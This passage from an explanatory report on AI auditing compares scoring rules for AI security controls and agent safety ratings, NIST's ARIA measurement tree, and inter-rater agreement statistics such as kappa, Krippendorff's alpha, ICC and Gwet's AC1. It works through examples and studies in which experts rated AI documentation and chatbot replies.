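| TorchServe | 268 → 230 | 260 → 216 | 324 → 324 |
| Ultralytics | 298 → 256 | 284 → 238 | 324 → 324 |
| Cassava example | 324 → 266 | 324 → 248 | 324 → 324 |

Under the strict variant, all five projects got the worst possible total, 324, both before and after the improvements. Each attack had at least one core mitigation that relied on a control scored 0, which was enough to give the attack the worst score. KServe, a platform for running AI models, had some protection on nine of the 15 controls assessed, yet it got the same total as a small demonstration project that scored 0 on all 15. Two assessors could disagree about many of the controls and still both report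 324, so a reader could learn almost nothing from their agreement.

The researchers recommend first trying a rule on a few representative projects. If the rule rates more than, say, 90% of attacks at the worst level for most of those projects, it is too strict to be useful with the evidence available.

The researchers also used a solver, a program that searches for counterexamples, to check that raising a control's score could never make an attack look more feasible. It found no exception in any possible combination of scores. This is a good property for a scoring rule, since nobody should lose marks for improving security. But the check doesn't show that the researchers assigned the right controls to each mitigation. "Deterministic" in the paper's title describes only the calculation. People still assign the scores, and two assessors who scored the same projects did not always agree.

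### Stripes, gates and the strength of evidence

Naik and colleagues at the company Algen.AI rate AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Their scheme gives one released version of an agent between 0 and 7 stripes. It covers 40 capabilities, such as ensuring that a run eventually stops and holding risky actions until a person approves them. Three AI judges rate each capability from 0 to 3, and the median becomes that capability's rating.

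The scheme records the strength of the evidence separately from how strong the safeguard appears. From weakest to strongest, the kinds of evidence are documentation, code, the developer's own runs, a published test suite that anyone can rerun, and tests run by the assessor or an independent third party. An auditor can therefore report that a safeguard appears strong but is supported only by documentation. Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels similarly separate an auditor's conclusion from how certain the auditor can be of it.

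Naik and colleagues calculate the score by multiplying each rating by a credit for its evidence. The credit is 0.5 for documentation and usually 0.7 for code. A strong safeguard known only from documentation gets 3/3 × 0.5 = 0.50, while an adequate safeguard visible in the code gets 2/3 × 0.7 = 0.47. A developer could therefore score slightly higher by describing a strong safeguard than by building an adequate one. The researchers publish the ratings and evidence levels beside the score, so readers can at least see when this has happened.

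The score is a weighted mean out of 100, in which capabilities that could prevent serious harm count up to three times as much as minor ones. An agent earns one stripe for every 12.5 points, but three gates can limit it to fewer stripes than its score would earn.

- **Basics:** The agent gets 0 stripes if it scores below 1 for explaining its purpose, explaining how to run it, describing its tools, or keeping passwords and keys out of the published code.
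- **Safety:** It gets at most 1 stripe if it scores below 2 on any of six safety capabilities, one of which applies only to agents that run code.
- **Demonstration:** It gets at most 2 stripes until someone has shown the safety behaviours in actual runs. The seventh stripe requires independent testing.

In a hypothetical example, an agent scores 51.25, which is enough for four stripes, but it gets only two because nobody has demonstrated its safety behaviours in a run.

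Naik and colleagues applied the scheme to 30 public agents. They looked only at code and documentation, so no agent could get more than two stripes. Seventeen agents got one stripe and one got two. For the other 12, the judges lacked evidence on something that could change the level, so the result was "undetermined" and the researchers reported a range. The range was zero to one stripe for nine agents and one to two for three.

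They then tested how far the levels depended on their own choices. The safety gate normally applies to ratings below 2. When they applied it only to ratings below 1, 13 of the 30 levels changed, and the number of agents with two stripes rose from 1 to 14. They also ran 2,000 trials that randomly changed the evidence credits, severity weights, stripe width and low-confidence cut-offs at the same time. No trial changed more than one final level, although a typical one changed the number of stripes earned by score alone for nine agents.

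The researchers set the gate thresholds by their own judgement, without outside experts, and have not yet checked them against actual harm. So for nearly half of these agents, the level depended on a threshold that another team might reasonably have set elsewhere. The exact weights made little difference to the results.

That last conclusion may not hold for other audits. Most of the agents scored high enough for three stripes, but a gate held them at one or two, so their scores could change substantially without affecting the result. The score was the limiting factor for only one agent. If auditors had evidence from actual runs, more agents could pass the demonstration gate, and the weights might then affect the ratings.

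### Three kinds of test in one index

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had a harder version of the same problem in its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), because it had to combine different kinds of test. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The applications had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, plan meals, or plan trips.

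Each application could go through three kinds of test. In model testing, NIST sent it a fixed set of prompts, such as a request for a hamburger recipe for someone with coeliac disease. In red teaming, people tried to make it break its rules, for example by suggesting ingredients the user had ruled out. In field testing, people used it for a task of their own, such as planning a meal they might cook. Trained annotators labelled the conversations, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires.

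NIST combines all this in a "measurement tree", which *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains. The individual labels and answers are at the bottom. The level above summarises each question across many conversations, and the next summarises all the annotators' labels or all the users' answers. Above that is one score for each kind of test, and at the top is the overall index. The designers choose how to summarise the data at each point in the tree. In the pilot they mostly used means, with some medians for field testing, and took the maximum of the three test scores as the overall index.

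The scores run from 0 to 10, and higher means riskier. The table shows three of the results NIST (2025) published, with a mean added for comparison.

| | Trip planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall index (maximum) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
| Mean of the three tests | 1.99 | 3.38 | 4.16 |

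The meal planner's index of 6.30 comes entirely from the fixed prompts, while field testing gave it only 2.80. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems the annotators spotted, that the application may handle scripted prompts poorly, or that the prompts may not resemble normal use. They also note that the high model-testing scores came from small samples.

Using the maximum score as the index makes sense for anyone who wants to know the worst result. But small samples produce more extreme scores by chance, so the least reliable test can easily determine the whole index.

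Choices lower down the tree also affect the overall rating. For the television guide, field testers' answers to five questions gave scores of 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0. NIST took the median, 5.00. The mean, 3.33, would have reduced the field-testing score from 4.29 to about 3.46. Red teaming would then have had the highest score, and the overall index would have been 3.55. The zero was for the question about spoilers, while the high scores were for the guide being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying. So the index of 4.29 mostly reflects users' disappointment, even though the task was about avoiding spoilers.

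Anyone can do these recalculations because NIST published the whole tree rather than only an index. This is a good reason for auditors to publish their intermediate scores. However, the tree doesn't yet show how uncertain each score is, and Greenberg and colleagues warn against using the pilot to rank models. The three applications in the table also performed different tasks.

NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* states that the programme is not meant for oversight or certification. NIST has since moved further towards assessments that organisations design for themselves, and in August 2026 it published a draft method for them, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). Customised assessments may suit each organisation better, but organisations that choose different tests and ways of summarising results will not have comparable scores.

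### Should missing evidence count as failure?

An audit's score can depend heavily on how the auditor treats unclear cases. In one set of 741 labels from the ARIA pilot, annotators judged whether an application had broken its rules. They answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times. The violation rate is 29% if the auditor leaves out the unclear cases, 25% if the auditor counts them as compliant, and 40% if the auditor counts them as violations.

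Huang and colleagues count missing evidence as failure. For each control, they list the files in which an assessor may look for evidence, and if the assessor finds nothing there, the score is 0. The main argument for this is that if auditors ignored gaps, an organisation could improve its rating by withholding whatever made it look bad. Caution is another reason, since a safeguard that nobody can find is a poor basis for trusting a system that could do serious harm.

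Leaving even one capability unassessed can change a system's rating. In Naik and colleagues' invented example, the judges could not assess one minor capability. Before the gates apply, the system scores 51.25 and gets four stripes if that capability is left out, but scores 48.24 and gets three stripes if it is counted as zero.

The argument against scoring missing evidence as 0 is that evidence can be missing for reasons unrelated to the system. Huang and colleagues would give a company that keeps its incident plan on an internal website the same 0 as a company with no plan. They reduced this problem by assessing only the 15 of their 62 controls that could leave traces in public code, but they accept that their method may still make attacks look more feasible than they are.

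Sometimes evidence is missing because the auditor left it out. In Naik and colleagues' study, the AI judges saw a selection of each agent's files, with a median of 11, although the median agent had more than 130. In all 22 cases where the judges failed to assess a gate capability, the material they said they needed was in the published release but not in the selection. In three of these cases, it was in the introductory file, after the point where the file was cut off.

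All nine results with a lower end of zero stripes came from the rules for missing evidence, and no agent failed the basics gate on the evidence itself. If the researchers had reported those results as plain zeros, readers would have blamed the developers for a limit on how much text the judges could see.

Leaving missing evidence out of the score can also skew it. Agents with more complete evidence tended to score higher, and this pattern was weaker but still present when the researchers looked only at capabilities that judges had rated for nearly every agent. Better-built agents may also be better documented, or the selection of files may have suited some agents more than others. The study can't separate these explanations.

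The "undetermined" range is a reasonable compromise, but it still involves a choice about how to treat missing evidence. Naik and colleagues require anyone who reports a level to give the range as well, but they use the lower end as the headline level, so someone who reads only the headline sees much the same result as if missing evidence had counted as failure. Ignoring the unassessed gate capabilities would have changed 11 of the 30 headline levels, almost as many as moving the safety threshold. They adopted their rule after seeing the results under an earlier one, which is a reason to test it on new agents.

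In the next version, they plan to leave a result open if the judges did not see the relevant material, and to count it as a failure if the release does not contain that material. This seems fairer than a single rule because it doesn't hold developers responsible for the auditor's omissions. It would still need a third category for evidence that an organisation has but refuses to share. Brundage and colleagues would generally count such a refusal against the organisation.

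An auditor can also leave a question unanswered without forcing anyone to take a risk. If the auditor reports that the quality of the housing tool's monitoring is unknown, the city can still refuse to use the tool until somebody produces the missing logs.

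## How agreement between assessors is measured

Fixed rules for combining scores make a rating repeatable only if different assessors give the same scores. Researchers check this by having two or more people score the same evidence independently, then calculating a statistic that measures their agreement. Several such statistics are common, and they can give very different values for the same scores.

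Huang and colleagues published enough data to try most of these measures. One assessor, A, scored up to 15 security controls on each open-source project in their study, from 0 (weakest) to 3 (strongest). A second assessor, B, independently rescored two of the projects, KServe and vLLM, which are both software for running AI models. B used the same frozen copy of the code and was limited to the same list of evidence files, so the exercise tested only scoring.

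### Matches and lucky matches

The table shows the 30 pairs of scores. On three controls, for example, A gave a 0 and B gave a 1.

| | B gave 0 | B gave 1 | B gave 2 | B gave 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gave 0 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| A gave 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| A gave 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| A gave 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 30 |

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which the assessors gave the same score. The matches lie on the diagonal and add up to 18, so A and B agreed on 60% of the 30 controls.

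Some of those matches could be luck. Suppose A and B had each kept their own set of scores but dealt them out to the controls at random. A had 13 zeros and B had 12, so both would have given a 0 to about 13/30 × 12/30, or 17%, of the controls. Doing the same for the other scores and adding up the results gives the agreement expected by chance:

$$P_e = \frac{13 \times 12 + 7 \times 7 + 9 \times 9 + 1 \times 2}{30 \times 30} = \frac{288}{900} = 0.32$$

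Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, $P_o$, with this figure:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.60 - 0.32}{1 - 0.32} = 0.41$$

The assessors agreed on 60% of items, while chance alone would have produced 32% agreement. Kappa divides their 28-point gain over chance by the largest possible gain, 68 points, which gives 0.41. A negative kappa would mean that they agreed less often than expected by chance. Kappa is suited to audits in which the same two assessors score every item and the categories have no order, such as "compliant", "non-compliant" and "not applicable".

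With only 30 pairs, the value is uncertain. A rough standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{P_o(1 - P_o)}{n(1 - P_e)^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{30 \times 0.68^2}} \approx 0.13$$

which gives a 95% interval of about 0.15 to 0.67. Even that is probably too narrow, because the formula treats the 30 pairs as independent and the same 15 controls appear twice. Calculated separately, kappa is 0.25 for KServe and 0.58 for vLLM, but with 15 controls each, that difference could easily be noise.

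### Credit for near misses

Ordinary kappa treats a 0 against a 1 as just as bad as a 0 against a 3. Weighted kappa instead gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with its size:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average penalty observed}}{\text{average penalty expected by chance}}$$

With linear weights, the penalty is the number of points between the two scores. Quadratic weights square that number, so a three-point gap carries nine times the penalty of a one-point gap.

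A and B disagreed on 12 controls, by one point on 11 of them and by two points on the other. The linear penalties add up to 13, an average of 0.43 per control, while pairing their scores at random would give an average of 1.04. Linear-weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.43/1.04 = 0.58. The quadratic penalties average 0.50 against an expected 1.84, which gives 0.73. The quadratic value is higher because random pairing would produce many wide gaps, and squaring greatly increases the penalties for those.

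Weighted kappa is usually the better choice for ordered scores like these, but it assumes a penalty for each size of disagreement, and that penalty should depend on how the scores are used. Huang and colleagues argue that differences between assessors are unlikely to dominate their results, because nearly all the differences are a single point. But seven of the 12 disagreements were between a 0 and a higher score. Under their rule, a single 0 on a mandatory control can be enough to give an attack the worst feasibility level, so some of these one-point differences could change the results substantially. Recalculating the results from B's scores would test this better than any weighted kappa.

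### What A and B disagreed about

They disagreed about nine controls on at least one of the projects.

| Control | KServe: A, B | vLLM: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scanning | 0, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Incident response | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Checksums or signatures for releases | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Access control | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Query limits | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Abuse detection | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Policy for reporting vulnerabilities | 2, 3 | 2, 2 |
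| Inventory of components | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Threat modelling | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Huang and colleagues found that assessors disagreed mainly where documentation described a practice but no separate artefact proved it. For instance, a project's documents might describe vulnerability scanning when no automated check blocks unsafe code. One assessor could give credit for the description while the other looked for the check.

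Neither assessor was consistently more generous. B scored higher in seven of the 12 disagreements and A in five. For vulnerability scanning, A gave the higher score on one project and B on the other. They even disagreed about whether KServe had a query limit at all, although the anchors for query limits look very clear.

The totals don't show most of this disagreement. A gave KServe 16 points and B gave it 19, but both gave vLLM 12 despite differing on four of its 15 controls. A scored two of those four one point higher than B and the other two one point lower, so the differences cancelled out. Both also gave vLLM seven 0s, four 1s and four 2s, so even comparing how often they used each score would not reveal the differences.

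The 60% figure also overstates the assessors' agreement a little. In half of the 18 matches, both assessors found nothing. On the other 21 controls, where at least one of them gave some credit, they agreed on only nine. Assessors generally find it easier to agree that a file is missing than to agree on how good it is, so they might agree less often on a mature project with plenty of evidence.

After comparing scores, the two assessors re-examined the disputed evidence and kept the lower score if the evidence was still ambiguous. B scored five of the 30 controls lower than A did, but the paper's baseline scores match A's on all 30, so B's scores changed none of the published ones. Either the assessors chose A's score for all five after re-examining the evidence, or the baseline is A's original scoring.

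### More assessors and missing scores

A public audit programme might have ten firms, each scoring a different but overlapping set of companies. Cohen's kappa doesn't fit that design, because it needs the same two assessors throughout. Krippendorff's alpha does, since it works with any number of assessors and tolerates missing scores:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between scores for the same item. $D_e$ is the average disagreement between all pairs of scores, whether or not they belong to the same item. The calculation excludes any item with only one score, because there is nothing to compare it with.

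The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. If every mismatch counts as 1, then $D_o$ for A and B is 12/30 = 0.40, $D_e$ is 0.69, and alpha is 0.42. If the measure accounts for the order of the scores, alpha is 0.71. These values are close to the corresponding kappas, as they usually are with two assessors and no missing scores.

Alpha pools everyone's scores, so it treats assessors as interchangeable. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) points out that alpha doesn't distinguish systematic bias from random error. An alpha of 0.6 could mean that one firm is always a point stricter than the rest, or that all the firms are erratic. The first problem is much easier to fix, so a programme should publish each firm's average score alongside alpha.

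Fleiss' kappa is a simpler alternative when every item has the same number of assessors, no scores are missing and the categories have no order. It treats a one-point disagreement the same as a three-point one, so it is a poor choice for a scale from 0 to 3.

### One assessor or the average of several

The intraclass correlation (ICC) treats scores as numbers on an evenly spaced scale. It estimates how much of the variation in the scores comes from real differences between the systems:

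$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between systems}}{\text{variance between systems} + \text{variance between assessors} + \text{leftover variance}}$$

The variance between assessors reflects how much stricter some are than others overall. The remaining variance covers everything else, such as an assessor misreading one file.

In practice, researchers estimate the ICC from three mean squares, which measure the variation between items ($MS_B$), between assessors ($MS_R$) and in what remains ($MS_E$). For *R* assessors and *n* items, the version for a single assessor is

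$$\text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{MS_B - MS_E}{MS_B + (R-1)MS_E + R(MS_R - MS_E)/n}$$

and the version for the average of all *R* assessors is

$$\text{ICC}(2,R) = \frac{MS_B - MS_E}{MS_B + (MS_R - MS_E)/n}$$

For A and B, the mean squares are 1.64, 0.15 and 0.25. The ICC is therefore 0.73 for one assessor and 0.85 for the average of the two. These values are only illustrative, because Geijer and colleagues cite a recommendation for at least three raters and 30 varied items.

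The average of several assessors' scores is more reliable than one assessor's score because individual errors partly cancel out. If the ICC for one assessor is *r*, the ICC for the average of *k* similar assessors is $kr/(1 + (k-1)r)$. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, three raters judged chatbot answers for patient safety, and the ICC was 0.25 for one rater and 0.49 for the average of three. By the same formula, the ICC would exceed 0.80 only if the scores of at least 13 such raters were averaged.

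Whether to report the reliability of one assessor's scores or of several assessors' averaged scores depends on how they will be used. *Better Together*, which tested a rubric for US intelligence reports, gives both figures for this reason. If one firm will audit each company, the single-assessor figure is the relevant one, and a study that reports only the figure for averaged scores makes the audit look more reliable than it will be.

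A researcher must also choose between measuring consistency and absolute agreement. If one auditor always scores a point lower than another, their scores are perfectly consistent and rank the companies identically, but they don't agree. Consistency is enough to rank companies, but absolute agreement matters when a company must score at least 2 to pass. Geijer and colleagues say an ICC is impossible to understand unless researchers report such settings.

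The ICC also depends on which systems the assessors score. Suppose differences between assessors and leftover error together contribute a variance of 0.25. If the systems range from terrible to excellent and their variance is 1, the ICC is 1/1.25 = 0.80. If they all come from leading developers with similar practices and their variance is 0.25, the ICC is 0.25/0.50 = 0.50. The assessors disagree by the same amount in both cases, but their scores are much less useful for telling the leading developers' systems apart.

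### When nearly every score is the same

Kappa has a more extreme version of this problem. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters scored AI models that analyse satellite and map data. For one attribute, they agreed on 13 of 14 models, yet kappa was 0.00. This can happen when one rater gives every model the same score and the other makes a single exception. The agreement expected by chance is then also 13/14, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is zero.

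The paper also incorrectly reports a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which the raters agreed about all 14 models. Kappa would be 1 if the raters had used more than one score across the models. If they had given every model the same score, the formula would be zero divided by zero, which *ragR* (2026) correctly describes as undefined.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, or the prevalence problem. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, it tends to appear with two raters and two outcomes when one outcome accounts for more than about 60% of cases. In audits, the share will often be much higher, because most companies presumably meet most basic requirements.

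Gwet's AC1 is the usual alternative. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently:

$$\text{AC1} = \frac{P_o - P_e^*}{1 - P_e^*}, \qquad P_e^* = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(1 - \pi_k)$$

*K* is the number of categories and $\pi_k$ is the share of all scores in category *k*. When one category dominates, $P_e^*$ shrinks towards zero and AC1 stays close to percentage agreement. AC1 can be used with two or more assessors and unordered categories. For A and B, $P_e^*$ is 0.23 and AC1 is 0.48, which is only slightly above kappa because no single score dominates.

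AC1 also has a serious weakness for audits. Suppose a careful auditor checks 100 requirements and finds that a company meets 95 of them. A lazy auditor ticks "met" 100 times without looking. They agree on 95% of the requirements, and AC1 is also 0.95, although the lazy auditor has missed every failure. Kappa is 0, which is more useful here because the scores contain no evidence that the lazy auditor can recognise a failure.

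So I would not call kappa's low values a simple malfunction. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites Vach and Gerke's argument that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the model of chance rather than repairing the original measure. A report should give the full table of paired scores, or at least the agreement on passes and on failures separately. In the example, either would show that the auditors agreed on none of the five failures.

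### What seven ratings can show

Agreement is harder to measure reliably with small samples. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways of governing AI models while they are in use, from 1 (deployable now) to 4 (speculative). An engineer who had not been involved in the paper independently rated seven of them, chosen at random. The two raters agreed exactly on five and differed by one point on the other two.

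Quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.74, linear-weighted kappa 0.63 and unweighted kappa 0.53. The abstract gives only the highest figure, but Ansari had committed to quadratic weights before comparing any ratings. Ansari reports all three figures in the paper and warns against relying on them. Changing a single rating would move the quadratic-weighted kappa by about 0.13. It would have been 0.87 if the raters had also agreed on one more mechanism, a way of cryptographically signing an AI agent's actions.

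The rough formula used earlier gives the unweighted kappa an interval from about 0 to more than 1, but kappa can't exceed 1. Seven ratings are too few for the formula, and too few to rule out either very poor or excellent agreement.

The ratings were also lopsided, since five of Ansari's seven were 1s. The published coefficients imply that the raters agreed on one 2 and one 3. If they had both given a 1 to the mechanism they rated 3, they would still have agreed on five of seven, but quadratic-weighted kappa would have fallen from 0.74 to 0.36. The result therefore depends heavily on which seven mechanisms the random draw picked.

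The reasons for the two disagreements are more informative than the coefficient. On monitoring a model's written reasoning, Ansari rated the mechanism deployable because several companies already show users some of that reasoning, while the engineer gave it a 2 because showing the reasoning doesn't mean anyone can trust it. Ansari had predicted in a sealed note that the raters might differ on both mechanisms. An author and an outsider independently found the same two mechanisms hard to rate, so the descriptions of those mechanisms probably need work.

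Larger samples narrow the interval only slowly, because its width shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Halving the interval for A and B would take about 120 pairs of scores.

### The usual cut-offs

The table lists the main statistics, the designs they fit and their values for A and B. Huang and colleagues reported percentage agreement and the three kappas, and the other values can be calculated from their published scores. AC2 adapts AC1 to ordered scores, and *PrivDev* (2026) gives its quadratic weights.

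| Statistic | Design it fits | Value for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Any two assessors, with no correction for luck | 60% |
| Cohen's kappa | The same two assessors score everything, in unordered categories | 0.41 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | The same two assessors, with ordered scores | 0.58 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | The same, with wide gaps costing much more | 0.73 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, unordered | Any number of assessors, missing scores allowed | 0.42 |
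| Krippendorff's alpha, ordered | The same, with ordered scores | 0.71 |
| ICC, one assessor | Numerical scores that one assessor will give in practice | 0.73 |
| ICC, average of two | Numerical scores that two assessors will average in practice | 0.85 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more assessors, unordered categories, one of them dominant | 0.48 |
| Gwet's AC2, quadratic | The same, with ordered scores | 0.84 |

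Researchers usually interpret such values with one of two sets of cut-offs. Landis and Koch called a kappa almost perfect above 0.80, substantial above 0.60, moderate above 0.40, fair above 0.20, and slight if lower but still positive. They acknowledged that these bands were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. Krippendorff's cut-offs are stricter. An alpha of at least 0.80 supports firm conclusions, an alpha from 0.667 to 0.80 supports only tentative ones, and data with a lower alpha are too unreliable to use.

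By these standards, the scores from A and B could be unusable (an alpha of 0.42), good enough for tentative conclusions (0.71) or almost perfect (an AC2 of 0.84). The rough interval for kappa alone runs from "slight" to "substantial" agreement. Geijer and colleagues say that the Landis and Koch labels shouldn't be applied to AC1, but people still do it. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, the same set of psychiatric diagnoses had a kappa of 0.57 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.76 ("substantial").

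*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) proposes cut-offs for AI evaluation that rise with the stakes. Alpha should be at least 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or fairness, and 0.80 when scores decide whether a company can release a model or has complied with a rule. Raising the cut-off this way makes sense, but the exact numbers are conventions, and Caban warns that they could become boxes to tick.

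Caban also surveyed 55 papers, mostly about evaluating AI agents, and found that 26 (47%) reported no chance-corrected statistic. The sample was meant to cover different kinds of failure, so that percentage isn't an estimate for the whole field. Caban and three AI models coded every paper independently. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.83 on which statistic a paper reported, but only 0.54 on whether that statistic suited the study's design. The second value is below Caban's own minimum, so Caban treats the estimate that 80% of the papers fell short as uncertain, with a range from 61% to 84%.

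The right cut-off depends on how much harm disagreement would cause, which depends on how people use the scores, so no formula can supply it. An alpha of 0.75 may be acceptable for a report that helps a developer find weaknesses, but not for one that triggers a fine. For an audit with a pass mark, it would be more useful to know how often a second assessor would have reversed the verdict. A company or regulator can decide whether that rate is tolerable without a verbal label for it.

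### How unreliability builds up

Agreement on scores is only one step of an assessment, and problems at several steps can add up. Caban models this for tests of AI agents, in which researchers generate tasks, simulate the users and then judge the results. Each stage gets a validity from 0 to 1, and the product sets a limit on the validity of the whole test:

$$V_{\text{total}} \leq V_1 \times V_2 \times V_3$$

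If the three stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of what they should capture, the limit is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42, even though no single stage loses more than 30%.

Caban estimates the first two values for τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Agents that did nothing passed 38% of its airline tasks, which gives 0.62 for the tasks. Comparing simulated users with real users who spoke Standard American English gives 0.88 for the simulation. These two values alone multiply to 0.55. Caban can't calculate the third value because a fixed program does the scoring, so there is no second judge to compare it with. Such a program is consistent but can make the same mistake every time. For example, a program that looks only for the word "Paris" would accept an answer saying that Paris is not the capital of France.

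Caban presents the formula as a conceptual model and says it isn't a proved theorem. I think even "limit" is too strong. If each of three stages spoils 30% of the tasks, 10% survive when the spoiled tasks are different at each stage, and 70% survive when they are the same. The formula gives 34%, which is right only if the stages fail independently. It also multiplies different kinds of quantities, since an agreement coefficient of 0.75 doesn't mean that 75% of the judgements are correct. The model is a useful warning against checking only one stage, but its output shouldn't appear in an audit report as a measurement.

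Errors can also build up within the scoring step, depending on how the auditor combines the scores. Averaging many scores tends to cancel independent errors, as happened with vLLM's totals. A rule based on the lowest score lets errors build up, because each extra item adds another chance for a mistake to decide the rating.

The Carnegie Mellon framework has 82 scores, and a single "Lagging" limits the whole system to a rating of 2. Suppose no item deserves a Lagging, but two auditors each give one by mistake 1% of the time, independently of each other. They would agree about 98% of the time on whether a given item is Lagging. But each would have only a 44% chance (0.99 to the power of 82) of scoring all 82 items without a mistake, so they would agree on whether the system meets the baseline only about half the time. Real auditors would probably make mistakes on the same ambiguous items, which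 would make their verdicts match more often without making them more accurate.

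## Studies in which several people rated the same material

The most direct way to learn whether assessors agree on scoring is to give them the same material and compare their scores. In such studies, agreement has ranged from close to barely better than chance, even among experts with a written rubric and some training.

### Reports, legal documents and chatbot replies

Raters agreed most closely in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a study of what AI developers and outside researchers publish about the social effects of AI models. Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored reports in seven categories, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. A report scored 0 in a category if it described no evaluation, 1 for a vague claim such as "We check for X", 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail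 to understand or repeat the evaluation.

Two volunteers independently scored each of 390 items. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 for the 140 items from reports released alongside a model and 0.83 for the 250 items from later reports. The pairs gave the same score to 333 items (85.4%) and differed by more than one point on 15.

Some of this agreement was easy to reach because about two-thirds of the scores for release-time reports were zeros, and raters often only had to notice that a report had nothing on a subject. Alpha allows for this, but percentage agreement doesn't.

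Legal experts agreed less when they judged compliance with the EU AI Act. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) contains 120 excerpts of technical documentation that an AI model wrote about fictional high-risk systems, such as tools for credit scoring or exam supervision. Each excerpt dealt with one article of the Act. The six assessors were law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers who specialised in regulation and had attended a training session. Three of them read each excerpt and scored the probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

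The experts' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, just below the 0.667 that Krippendorff requires for even tentative conclusions. They disagreed most about a credit-scoring system's risk management, which they scored 1, 5 and 5. They could mark a judgement as difficult but seldom did, so how difficult an auditor finds a judgement may not reliably predict whether a colleague would disagree with it.

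Psychiatrists who judged chatbot replies agreed with each other far less. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, wrote messages from imaginary people with mental health problems and collected 360 replies from four language models. Three certified psychiatrists scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and the severity of potential harm. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes going through the scales, scoring practice examples and discussing their differences.

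With all eight factors pooled, alpha was 0.147. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.269 for a single psychiatrist, so about 27% of the variation in one psychiatrist's scores reflected real differences between the replies. The ICC for the average of all three psychiatrists was 0.525. On individual factors, the single-rater ICC ranged from 0.087 for "boundaries" (how clear a reply was about the limits of what an AI can do) to 0.295.

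The psychiatrists also tended to disagree most about replies where mistakes would matter most. Their scores lay 0.60 points from their average on replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 on replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the most divisive subjects, although their figures show marginally more disagreement about replies that might reinforce hallucinations. The difference in disagreement between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.26 points.

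The psychiatrists rated only single replies. An auditor of a mental health app would also examine how the chatbot behaves over months of use, whether it passes emergencies to a human, and how its developer monitors it. Some of these might be much easier to score than single replies.

The psychiatrists' low coefficients are also partly due to the material they rated. The legal experts' scores had average standard deviations of 0.64 and 0.61 points on the two articles of the AI Act they disagreed about most. The psychiatrists' scores typically lay about half a point from their average, which for three scores implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.6. In points, then, the psychiatrists disagreed about as much as the legal experts did on those two articles. But Marino and colleagues had deliberately generated some compliant systems and some with violations, and their experts used the whole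 scale. The chatbot replies probably varied much less in quality, so similar disagreement in points produced lower coefficients.

### Checklists for research on medical AI

Medical researchers have tested their scoring tools more thoroughly. The tools in these studies are designed to assess published research, not products in use, but like an audit rubric, they have many criteria and an overall verdict.

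Several of these studies concern radiomics, in which researchers extract numerical features from medical scans and use them to predict, for example, whether a tumour is malignant. *METhodological RadiomICs Score (METRICS)* (Kocak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2024) introduced a checklist of 30 weighted items that produces a percentage and a quality category. In *Reproducibility of methodological radiomics score (METRICS)* (Akinci D'Antonoli, Cavallo and colleagues, 2025), six radiologists recruited through an open call used the checklist to score the same 34 papers, three of them after an hour of training and three without any. An earlier study by the same group, *Reproducibility of radiomics quality score* (Akinci D'Antonoli, Cavallo and colleagues, 2023), tested an older tool, the Radiomics Quality Score (RQS), on 33 papers.

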